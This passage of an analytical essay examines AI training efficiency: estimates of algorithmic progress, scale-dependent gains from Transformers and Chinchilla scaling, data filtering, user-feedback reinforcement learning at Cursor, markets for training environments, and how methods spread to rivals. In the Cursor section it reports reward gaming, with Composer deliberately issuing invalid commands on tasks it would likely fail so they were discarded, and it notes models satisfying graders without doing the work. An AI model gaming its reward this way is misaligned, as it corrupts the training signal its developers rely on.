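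Ho also gave a reason to doubt that efficiency could grow 10× a year over a long period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. Better data may explain much of the gap, and so may improvements whose value grows with scale.

The estimates differ partly because the studies hold different things fixed. The lowest rates, below about 2× a year, mostly describe better algorithms alone or very small models. The highest describe catch-up at a chosen test score, with every kind of help allowed. Rates of roughly 3× to 10× a year are the most plausible for software as a whole, but that range doesn't settle whether software or training compute contributes more to growth in effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute is growing 5× a year, so software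 would contribute less at 3× and more at 10×.

| Estimate | Rate per year | Period | What is held fixed | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 fit | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss | Treats all developers as equally efficient, which could push the rate up or down; omits post-training |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | about 3.5× | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro score and developer | Misses developers that improve faster than others |
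| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone | 6× (1–50×) | mainly 2023–2025 | Capability on many benchmarks | Depends on three Llama families |
| MIRI, cheapest models | 16× median, 60× weighted average | 2023–2025 | Intelligence Index score | Outliers and wasteful early models make lines steeper |
| Gundlach, NanoGPT | 1.6× (2.2× with data) | 2019–2026 | Loss and model size; also data for the lower rate | Tiny model; some tricks suit only this contest |
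| Amodei's guess | 4× | 2025 | Not stated | May count hardware gains twice; outsiders can't check it |
| Byrnes, learning algorithms | 1.3× | 2018–2026 | Data, hardware and training goals | Leaves out most other kinds of software progress |
| Anson Ho's synthesis | 10× (2–50×) | Early 2026 | Capability, counting all training compute | A personal judgement with little data on post-training |

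## Efficiency gains that grow with scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues calculate that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, based on the compute needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025; ICML 2026), they tried to trace that gain to particular inventions, but in small models they could account for less than a hundredth of it. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes in method that save more compute in larger training runs.

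Scale-dependent gains like these are awkward for anyone measuring effective compute, because a developer's efficiency multiplier then depends on how much compute it has.

### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Few components made much difference. The two largest gains, each a little under 2×, came from the Adam optimiser, which sets how far each parameter moves at every training step, and from a change in where the network rescales its internal signals. A newer way of marking each token's position in the text gave 1.44×, a newer activation function 1.17×, and newer learning-rate schedules less than 1.05×.

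The gains also overlap. Separate measurements of four of the changes implied that undoing them all would make the model need about 3.4 times as much compute. When the researchers undid them together, it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Multiplying the gains measured in separate ablations therefore overstates their combined effect.

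The biggest change of the period was the move to the Transformer from the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach the loss used in the ablations. For improvements they couldn't test, the researchers took estimates from other papers: about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. All these gains multiply to about 60×, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

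### Two curves with different slopes

The researchers then trained both designs at eight sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 11 million for the LSTMs, and fitted a power law to the best results of each. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at about 3 × 10¹⁶. This fourfold rise over a thirtyfold increase in compute is roughly consistent with the advantage growing as compute to the power 0.4. A Transformer with its later refinements removed had almost the same slope as the modern one, so those refinements seem to save about the same fraction of compute at every size, at least in this range.

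Gundlach and colleagues calculated another scale-dependent gain without training any models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for a bigger model. Under their rule, a hundred times the compute means a model about 29 times larger but only 3.5 times as much training text. In 2022, a DeepMind team, which trained a model called Chinchilla to test the idea, found that model size and training text should grow equally, so that a hundred times the compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the text. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested but diverge at larger ones. Switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and almost 10 at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

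Those are the amounts of compute that Gundlach and colleagues treat as the frontier in 2023 and 2025. Extending the curves that far gives these totals, measured against an LSTM:

| Source of the gain | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by the 2020 rule | 725× | 846× |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | almost 10× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |

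Because the gains multiply, logarithms are the sensible way to divide the credit, and on that basis the two scale-dependent changes account for about 90% of each total. The 2023 figure is within a factor of about three of the 22,000× the researchers set out to explain. A later revision of the paper puts the Transformer's measured advantage at 7.9× rising to 29×, but lowers the 2023 total to 3,360×, with a range of 485× to 35,860× under other assumptions. (The paper's ICML abstract still gives 6,930×.)

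### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the 2025 figures therefore depend on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude, and that the scale dependence might itself change with scale. Over that range, a small error in slope changes the result greatly. If the multiplier is 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and grows as compute to the power 0.4, it reaches about 10,600 at 10²³ FLOP, but with an exponent of 0.3 it reaches only about 2,400. The largest known runs exceed 10²³ FLOP by more than three orders of magnitude.

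Some of the difference in slope may come from poor tuning of the LSTMs. Engineers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, and they left out LSTM variants developed after 2018. Still, Transformers probably do scale more steeply than LSTMs, since Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found the same effect on speech in 2021.

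*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough outside check on the size of the effect. It uses translation results from the original 2017 Transformer paper, in which the best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and a Transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10¹⁸. From this and a similar comparison, it estimates the Transformer's advantage at 20–50×. The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives about 91× for models of that year, so its curves may already overestimate the advantage after an extrapolation of only two or three orders of magnitude. This comparison mixes different tasks, though, and wouldn't settle a twofold disagreement.

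Other evidence suggests that the paper understates scale dependence. It treats the gain from mixtures of experts as 2× at every scale, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. A commenter on the forum post *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* gets 3× to 6× from a third study, depending on what fraction of the model processes each token.

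Even if the extrapolation is correct, it leaves much of recent progress unexplained, because it implies a gain of about 2.2× a year and Anson Ho's best guess is 10×. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Gains without new inventions

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how researchers measured it. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. If developers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their runs, the usual method would show a further tenfold efficiency gain by 2025, or 39% a year, even though their algorithms had not changed.

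Gundlach and colleagues' curves also show that measured efficiency growth depends on the reference model. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over dense Transformers stays constant at 2×.

Byrnes also notes that Gundlach and colleagues explain nearly all of the 22,000× gain without counting inventions that made long inputs practical, which should have contributed something. He therefore suspects minor errors elsewhere in their accounting. For example, they may have overestimated the Transformer's advantage at large scale.

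How much this distorts a company's view of its own progress depends on how old its point of comparison is. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains a better one in 2026 with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It wants to know how much more efficient the new methods are.

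The natural calculation is to ask how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3×

But the new methods had three times as much compute to work with, and some of them may pay better at that scale. To remove this advantage, the company can train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is

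(2.5 × 10²⁵) ÷ 10²⁵ = 2.5×

Davidson cares about the fixed-compute figure because of a debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could improve AI software explosively while the supply of chips hardly grew. In that situation, nobody could rely on bigger training runs to increase the gain from an invention. Davidson thinks the correction is small for the figures companies quote, because they probably compare their methods with those of a few months earlier. Once a company adopts a method, it becomes part of the reference for the next comparison, so later figures leave out any further growth in its advantage over older methods. If the reference were always an LSTM, the figures would include that growth every year.

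The size of the correction is a guess. If the advantage of 2026 methods over 2025 ones grew with scale as steeply as that of Transformers over LSTMs, tripling the compute would raise the 2.5× gain to about 3.9×. Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to work this out. The 3.3× figure applies to a company that triples the compute in its training runs, and the 2.5× figure to a rival that adopts the same methods but can't buy more chips.

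### One gap in two units

The choice of reference changed Birch's share of effective compute by a few points, and it can change shares even when both developers use the same method. For example, a leader might train with 10²⁵ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁴, both using a new method whose multiplier over the old one grows as compute to the power 0.4. If the multiplier is 10 for the follower, it is 10 × 10^0.4, or about 25, for the leader.

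| | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10:1 |
| Multiplier over the old method | 25 | 10 | 2.5:1 |
| Effective compute in old-method units | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 25:1 |
| Effective compute in new-method units | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10:1 |

In old-method units, effective compute grows as compute to the power 1.4, so a leader with ten times the follower's compute has about 25 times its effective compute (10^1.4 ≈ 25). Someone who had only the old method would need about 25 times as much compute to get from the follower's level of capability to the leader's. The follower already has the new method, so it needs ten times its present compute to match the leader.

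A method that developers still use is the better reference for judging who can catch up with whom. With LSTMs as the reference, the leader would have 96% of the pair's effective compute instead of 91%, although both companies have the same method and the same chips as before. The exaggeration would grow with the gap. If the leader had 100 times as much raw compute, it would have about 630 times as much effective compute measured against LSTMs.

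The larger ratio does reflect a real effect, since extra compute is more valuable on a steeper curve. The revised version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives exponents of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. At those slopes, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss (the part that training can remove) by about 19% with a Transformer and 14% with an LSTM. When a whole field moves to a method with a steeper curve, a developer with ten times its rival's compute ends up further ahead in loss than it would have been under the old method, even if the rival switches on the same day.

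### Who can use a new method

Small developers can also lose out in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of unit, because some methods do little at the scale they can afford. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-independent improvements, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even make them worse.

Several techniques were tested on two language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing stored values between parts of the model, and sparse attention processes each token using only some of the earlier ones. A multiplier below one means that a technique reduced compute efficiency.

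| Technique | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Three compute-independent techniques together | 3.5× | 1.8× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The compute-dependent techniques did improve with model size, but the evidence is thin. The larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one, and training stopped at 50,000 steps, although the larger model needs about 600,000 to finish. The gain from the supposedly compute-independent techniques almost halved. The larger model with sparse attention also ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which is hard to reconcile with a multiplier below one.

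The historical estimates in the same paper support the distinction better. Sanderson and colleagues estimate efficiency gains of 7–11× for mixtures of experts and 20–50× for the Transformer, compared with about 1.7× each for two compute-independent techniques, layer normalisation and rotary position encoding. In the newsletter article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, concludes that only developers with enough compute get the largest gains.

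Efficiency gains that grow with scale weaken the access effect, through which better methods let developers with less compute reach a given capability. For example, a published method might break even at 10²² FLOP and have an efficiency multiplier that grows as compute to the power 0.4. A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP would get a 16× gain, and one with 10²³ would get 2.5×. A university group with 10²¹ would get 0.4×, so it would do better to keep the old method.

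Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' curves to estimate that a developer that kept up with the growth in compute had gained 21,400× in efficiency over the LSTM by 2025, while one that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP had gained 155×. If that pattern continues, a legal cap on the size of training runs would remain effective for longer than the usual estimates of software progress suggest, since developers under the cap would have fewer ways to improve efficiency.

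Large developers may also discover such methods first. Byrnes suggests that the Chinchilla correction took years to appear partly because the mistake cost little until runs became huge, and partly because finding it meant paying for many large runs. Davidson has argued against a strong version of this idea, saying that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can do frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get. That seems right, so the advantage in discovery belongs to perhaps a few dozen well-funded groups, not just the company with the most chips.

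Some methods favour small developers instead. Forethought cites a paper which claims that filtering out low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but does harm when it is plentiful. Reinforcement learning probably favours large developers, because it relies on the model sometimes succeeding, and small models succeed too rarely at hard tasks. Nobody has yet measured how the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

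DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer doesn't need the most compute to benefit from scale-dependent methods. Its final training run used less than a tenth as many chip-hours as the largest Llama 3.1 model's, and Josephson says that its most important techniques were compute-dependent. The effect is smaller still among the leaders, where even with an exponent of 0.4, a company with 50% more training compute than its rival would get a multiplier only about 18% higher from the same method.

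## Data, user feedback and training environments

Developers publish many of their methods, but the leading laboratories keep most of their training data private. Data can therefore give one developer an advantage even over a rival with nearly the same algorithms.

### How better text saves compute

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D assigns the same amount of compute to every token. A model with 7 billion parameters uses about 42 billion operations to train on one token, whether it comes from a chemistry textbook or from spam. If half of a training set contributed nothing to the model's performance, removing that half would produce an equally capable model with half the compute, an efficiency multiplier of two. Real text can't be separated cleanly into useful and useless halves, so researchers train models on different selections and compare how performance improves with compute.

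*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, used more than 500 models to test the effect of selecting pretraining data that resembles benchmark questions. The researchers started with two large collections of web text that had undergone basic cleaning. They measured how closely a sample of documents resembled practice questions from ten benchmarks, trained a classifier that needs little compute to find similar documents in the rest, and kept the top 10% of the text. Models trained on a whole collection needed 4.7 times as much compute to reach the same average score on those benchmarks. The compute gain over DCLM-Baseline, a strong public filter, was 1.8× on one collection and 2.5× on the other. These smaller figures better indicate a lead over rivals, because any developer can use the public filter.

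Even those figures overstate the method's general benefit, because much of the gain came from choosing text to suit the tests. On 39 other benchmarks, a model trained on the targeted text scored 44.2, while one trained with the public filter and the same compute scored 46.3, so the multiplier there was below one. When the researchers aimed their filter at those 39 benchmarks instead, their model scored 65.0 on the original ten, barely above the 64.8 of the public filter's model.

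Running a filter takes very little compute. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering as a safety measure, found that even its most thorough filter added less than 1% to training compute. *FLUX* (2026) reports that a newer filter let a 3-billion-parameter model use 34.4% less compute to match the score reached with DCLM's text, a multiplier of about 1.5. Finding such a filter can take hundreds of trial models, but the compute used to train them counts as research, not as part of the finished model's training compute.

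Filtering probably matters less as training runs grow. In the Apple study, the best filter kept 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP and 30% at 10²³. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on filtered and unfiltered samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Given enough compute, the larger models did best with no filter. They even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

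Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text starts to outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, a scale that growth of 5× a year would reach in a little under five years. The extrapolation is very long, since their largest sample had only 10 billion tokens, but it agrees in direction with Apple's result. Small developers seem to gain more from a good filter than large ones do.

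### How much of software progress is data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, considers Millidge's argument the best one for that view.

Forecasters call the AI progress that extra compute doesn't explain "algorithmic", although it includes gains from better data. Millidge sees few recent inventions big enough to account for it. The main one is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which depends on having good tasks. Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better.

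The data, by contrast, has changed a great deal. Developers have moved from barely sorted web pages to filtered text and synthetic text (text written by other models), both aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge's example is Phi, a series of small Microsoft models that trained largely on such text and did unusually well for their size. Developers also pay heavily for data. Millidge put the revenue of Surge AI and Scale AI, which hire people to write and grade training examples, at around $1 billion each. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a *Forbes* figure of about $1.2 billion for Surge in 2024.

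Qwen3 trained on more and better text than Llama 2, and more text takes more compute, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Phi is better evidence, and probably helps explain why Mertens and colleagues found Microsoft 60 times as efficient as small developers. But if a stronger model wrote the text, some of the saving is compute that somebody else paid for. The labelling firms' revenue shows that developers value data, but not how many FLOP it saves them.

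Ho accepts that data matters a lot but isn't convinced that it explains enough of the measured progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found extremely fast progress. The claim that few inventions were big enough to explain this progress can also be disputed. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists inventions that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, including an optimiser called Muon, which it credits with a gain of about 2× on its own.

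The answer may depend on how one measures capability. Text that resembles exam questions raises exam scores more than it improves prediction of ordinary web pages. Millidge's argument is therefore more persuasive for efficiency estimates based on benchmarks than for those based on loss, where Gundlach and colleagues allowed only 3× for better datasets. A proposal on the funding site Manifund would test this directly by training models with old and new methods on old and new data, in every combination and at several scales. The range of scales matters because results from small models could exaggerate the benefit of better data to a frontier laboratory.

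### Private text and records

Public text is running short for the largest models. DCLM's filter leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens. Mohri and colleagues note that this is less than the Chinchilla rule recommends for a trillion-parameter model. The developers with the most compute therefore have the greatest need for good text from other sources.

AI laboratories can license an archive or use data from their own products. A licence keeps text from rivals only if it is exclusive, since otherwise the publisher can sell the same articles to every laboratory. In-house records are harder to match. A company that runs a search engine or an office suite can see how people work in it, and competitors can't buy those records unless the company chooses to sell them.

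Smaller companies often have a reason to sell data. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a real user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete work process. An acquaintance at DeepSeek advised the founder of one profitable software company to stop making products and sell data, and the founder was tempted. Ten thousand of the cheapest records would cost about $1.5 million, enough to rent a thousand H100s for a month at $2 an hour each.

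Buyers can't easily judge the quality of training data. In one case that Huxiu describes, a 5-million-yuan order passed through subcontractors until the people doing the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. They did the first 5% carefully and padded the rest. Model developers now train with and without each supplier's data and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. These tests take compute, so a developer with spare chips can better judge the data it buys.

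A developer's in-house records grow with its market share, but an archive it licenses does not. Compute counts reflect either kind of data only through the operations needed to train on it.

### Learning from users

When people accept, edit or ignore a model's output, the product can log their choices as a training signal. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described this process in unusual detail. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

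Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward they used for retraining. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of success. After each update, Cursor releases the new model and gathers reactions to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours, before it trains again.

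The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. That is an improvement because programmers get fewer distractions, but it is not evidence that the model learned to write much better code.

Cursor uses a similar process for Composer, its coding agent, which carries out longer tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a test against the previous version, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The agent also found ways to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue them deliberately on tasks it was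 likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions.

Privacy terms limit how much of this feedback a developer can use. Business customers often forbid suppliers to train on their data, and consumers may be able to opt out. Suppose one company has 10 million users, 80% of them on terms that rule out training, and a rival has 4 million users, 25% of them on such terms. The first company can learn from 2 million users and the rival from 3 million. A company's share of users can therefore be a poor guide to its share of usable feedback.

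In the kind of training Cursor describes, the advantage of user data comes from having many users now. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so last year's logs are of little use, and a rival that wins the users over gets the same flow of feedback. This gives some reason to doubt that data is a moat, as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) calls it. Many people also expect user data to compound, because a better product attracts more users, whose feedback improves it further, and the same doubt applies.

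More users also bring diminishing returns, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Ten times as many users make the signal only about three times as precise. A rival with 1% of Tab's traffic would still have 4 million requests a day. Composer's apparently smaller gains than Tab's aren't evidence of diminishing returns, because the two products use different measures.

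Competitors can copy the method and partly replace the feedback. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. GitHub, which owns the rival assistant Copilot, used an automatic grader to train its edit-suggestion model on unlabelled code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate from a new in-house model.

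Cursor's later work relied on more than user feedback. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and credits the improvement to more training, harder practice tasks and new learning methods. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a benchmark Cursor designed, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8%. That is impressive for a company that didn't pretrain the model, but Cursor's user feedback hadn't been enough to put it ahead even on its own benchmark.

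On this evidence, user feedback gives a modest advantage that lasts about as long as the users stay. This could change as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge finished work. If each user gives only a few judgements a day, having many users will be worth more than it is for code completion.

Counts of training compute also miss part of this asset. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer pays for chips to generate the model's attempts. Cursor's model generates them while serving customers, so someone counting compute would probably record that generation as inference and only the updates as training.

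### Reinforcement learning environments

A developer without enough users can build environments in which to train its model. In January 2026 Barber and Denain published findings from 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI companies and frontier laboratories, nine consulted in calls and nine in writing. An environment consists of a setting, such as a copy of Airbnb's website with invented listings, and the actions a model can take there. A task adds an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and a grader that checks the result. One copied website can support hundreds of tasks.

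| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | often six or seven figures a quarter |

Frontier laboratories and newer developers both buy training environments. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites to train its ChatGPT agent. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If Anthropic spent $1 billion evenly over that year, six months of spending would equal about 6% of what it spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

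Much of the money pays for expertise. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that the supplier Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, and that it pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

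Good tasks are hard to make. Models find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the work, so builders have to test and repair each grader many times. Tasks also need the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing if all its attempts fail or all succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's contacts wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. The copied website can be used for years, but its tasks become too easy as models improve. A follower with a weaker model could still learn from tasks that are too easy for the leader's model.

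Training environments are of little use without chips. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, more than most tasks cost to buy. At that rate, a developer that bought a million tasks for $1,000 each would spend $1 billion on the tasks and another $2.4 billion on compute. A full count of training FLOP includes that compute but doesn't measure the quality of the tasks. If half of one developer's tasks are too broken or too easy to teach anything, it wastes about half its compute on them, but its FLOP total looks the same as that of a rival whose tasks all work.

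Market share helps a developer less with training environments than with user feedback. A developer with more revenue can buy more tasks, and one with a popular product has a better idea of what people want done, but a start-up with investors' money can buy from the same suppliers. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so a rival that accepts shared tasks can buy four to five times as many for the same budget. Laboratories that want secrecy can also build environments themselves, and one founder had seen substantially more of this recently.

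Chinese developers already buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms. The estimate comes from two entrepreneurs who heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers much more than environments. ChinaTalk reported that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a major part in improving models from Moonshot and Z.ai.

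Mercor reports that training a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 1,928 Mercor tasks raised its success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16% to 27%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Mercor sells such tasks, so it has an interest in the result, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it hopes to win more Chinese customers.

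American politicians may cut off this supply. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a Chinese state-media commentary on a *New York Post* report, quotes Representative Michael McCaul's warning that suppliers must stop working for China if they want US government contracts. One of those suppliers got only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from China, so it could give up that business at little cost.

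## How efficiency gains reach other developers

Chinese developers can buy practice tasks from the same suppliers as American developers. Training methods are seldom sold, but they spread when laboratories publish papers or release models for download, when researchers change jobs, when engineers work out a rival's method from a few public hints, and when developers train on the outputs of stronger models.

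### When copying narrows the gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), asks whether such "compute-poor" developers can make up the difference through efficiency. Ho argues that they would need gains that help them much more than the compute-rich, since a gain that helps both equally leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

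Who had the gain first also matters. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, then invents a method worth 3× and keeps it secret, which widens the gap in effective compute to 30:1. A follower that copies the method perfectly only gets back to 10:1, because the leader still has more chips. To get below 10:1, the follower needs an improvement that is of little use to the leader.

### Papers and open weights

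In 2024 DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. Older methods needed a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the scores.

The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, later built on GRPO for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists improvements taken from several other papers, such as skipping problems on which every attempt gets the same score. The institute also rebuilt the software that runs this training, which cut one run from about 15 days to 6. It released its code and data.

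OpenAI can read published papers on efficiency as easily as a university can. Ho points out that big laboratories still follow the academic literature, so published methods mostly do not help other developers catch up. Methods that work best at large scale may even widen the big laboratories' lead.

A developer that downloads an open-weight model gets the benefit of the compute used to train it, as well as the method. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Anyone who builds on it saves nearly all of that compute, while a laboratory with a better model of its own saves almost nothing. The benefit extends only to the level of the best open model, however, and companies can stop releasing weights. Baidu switched to open weights after R1 came out, but Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta was moving away from open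 releases less than two years after Mark Zuckerberg argued for them in an essay.

### People and hints

Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French developer, but others move from universities to the richest laboratories. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for living costs. This gap probably draws more knowledge toward developers with more compute than away from them.

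Engineers can also reconstruct a method without hiring anyone who knows it. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a system similar to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within about seven months of AlphaFold 2's first appearance. The team knew the general design but not the exact architecture, the training objective or many of the tricks. DeepMind published those details on the day RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

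Reasoning models spread similarly. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, compared with 79.2% for o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about ten times as much training compute as R1, but the guess depends on which model OpenAI started from.

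In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see the same cycle in each period since 2022. One laboratory jumps ahead, and the others identify what it did, reverse-engineer it and close the gap. Much of the help comes from knowing that something is possible, because followers can then judge which expensive experiments are worth running.

Other leading developers can also use hints about new methods, sometimes sooner than followers can. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy other developers'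 methods.

Economists have tried to measure how much companies gain from each other's research. In one estimate that Ho cites, a 10% increase in research by firms working on similar technology raises a company's market value by 2–3%. If that relationship held for much bigger changes, a tenfold increase in those firms' research would multiply the company's value by 1.6 to 2. Market value isn't effective compute, so this is a very loose comparison, but it gives no reason to expect a tenfold benefit.

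### How distillation works

Distillation is the most promising of these routes for a developer with little compute. In its original form, a smaller "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher assigns 70% to one word and 25% to another, the student learns from both numbers, which provide more information than the single word that appears in ordinary text.

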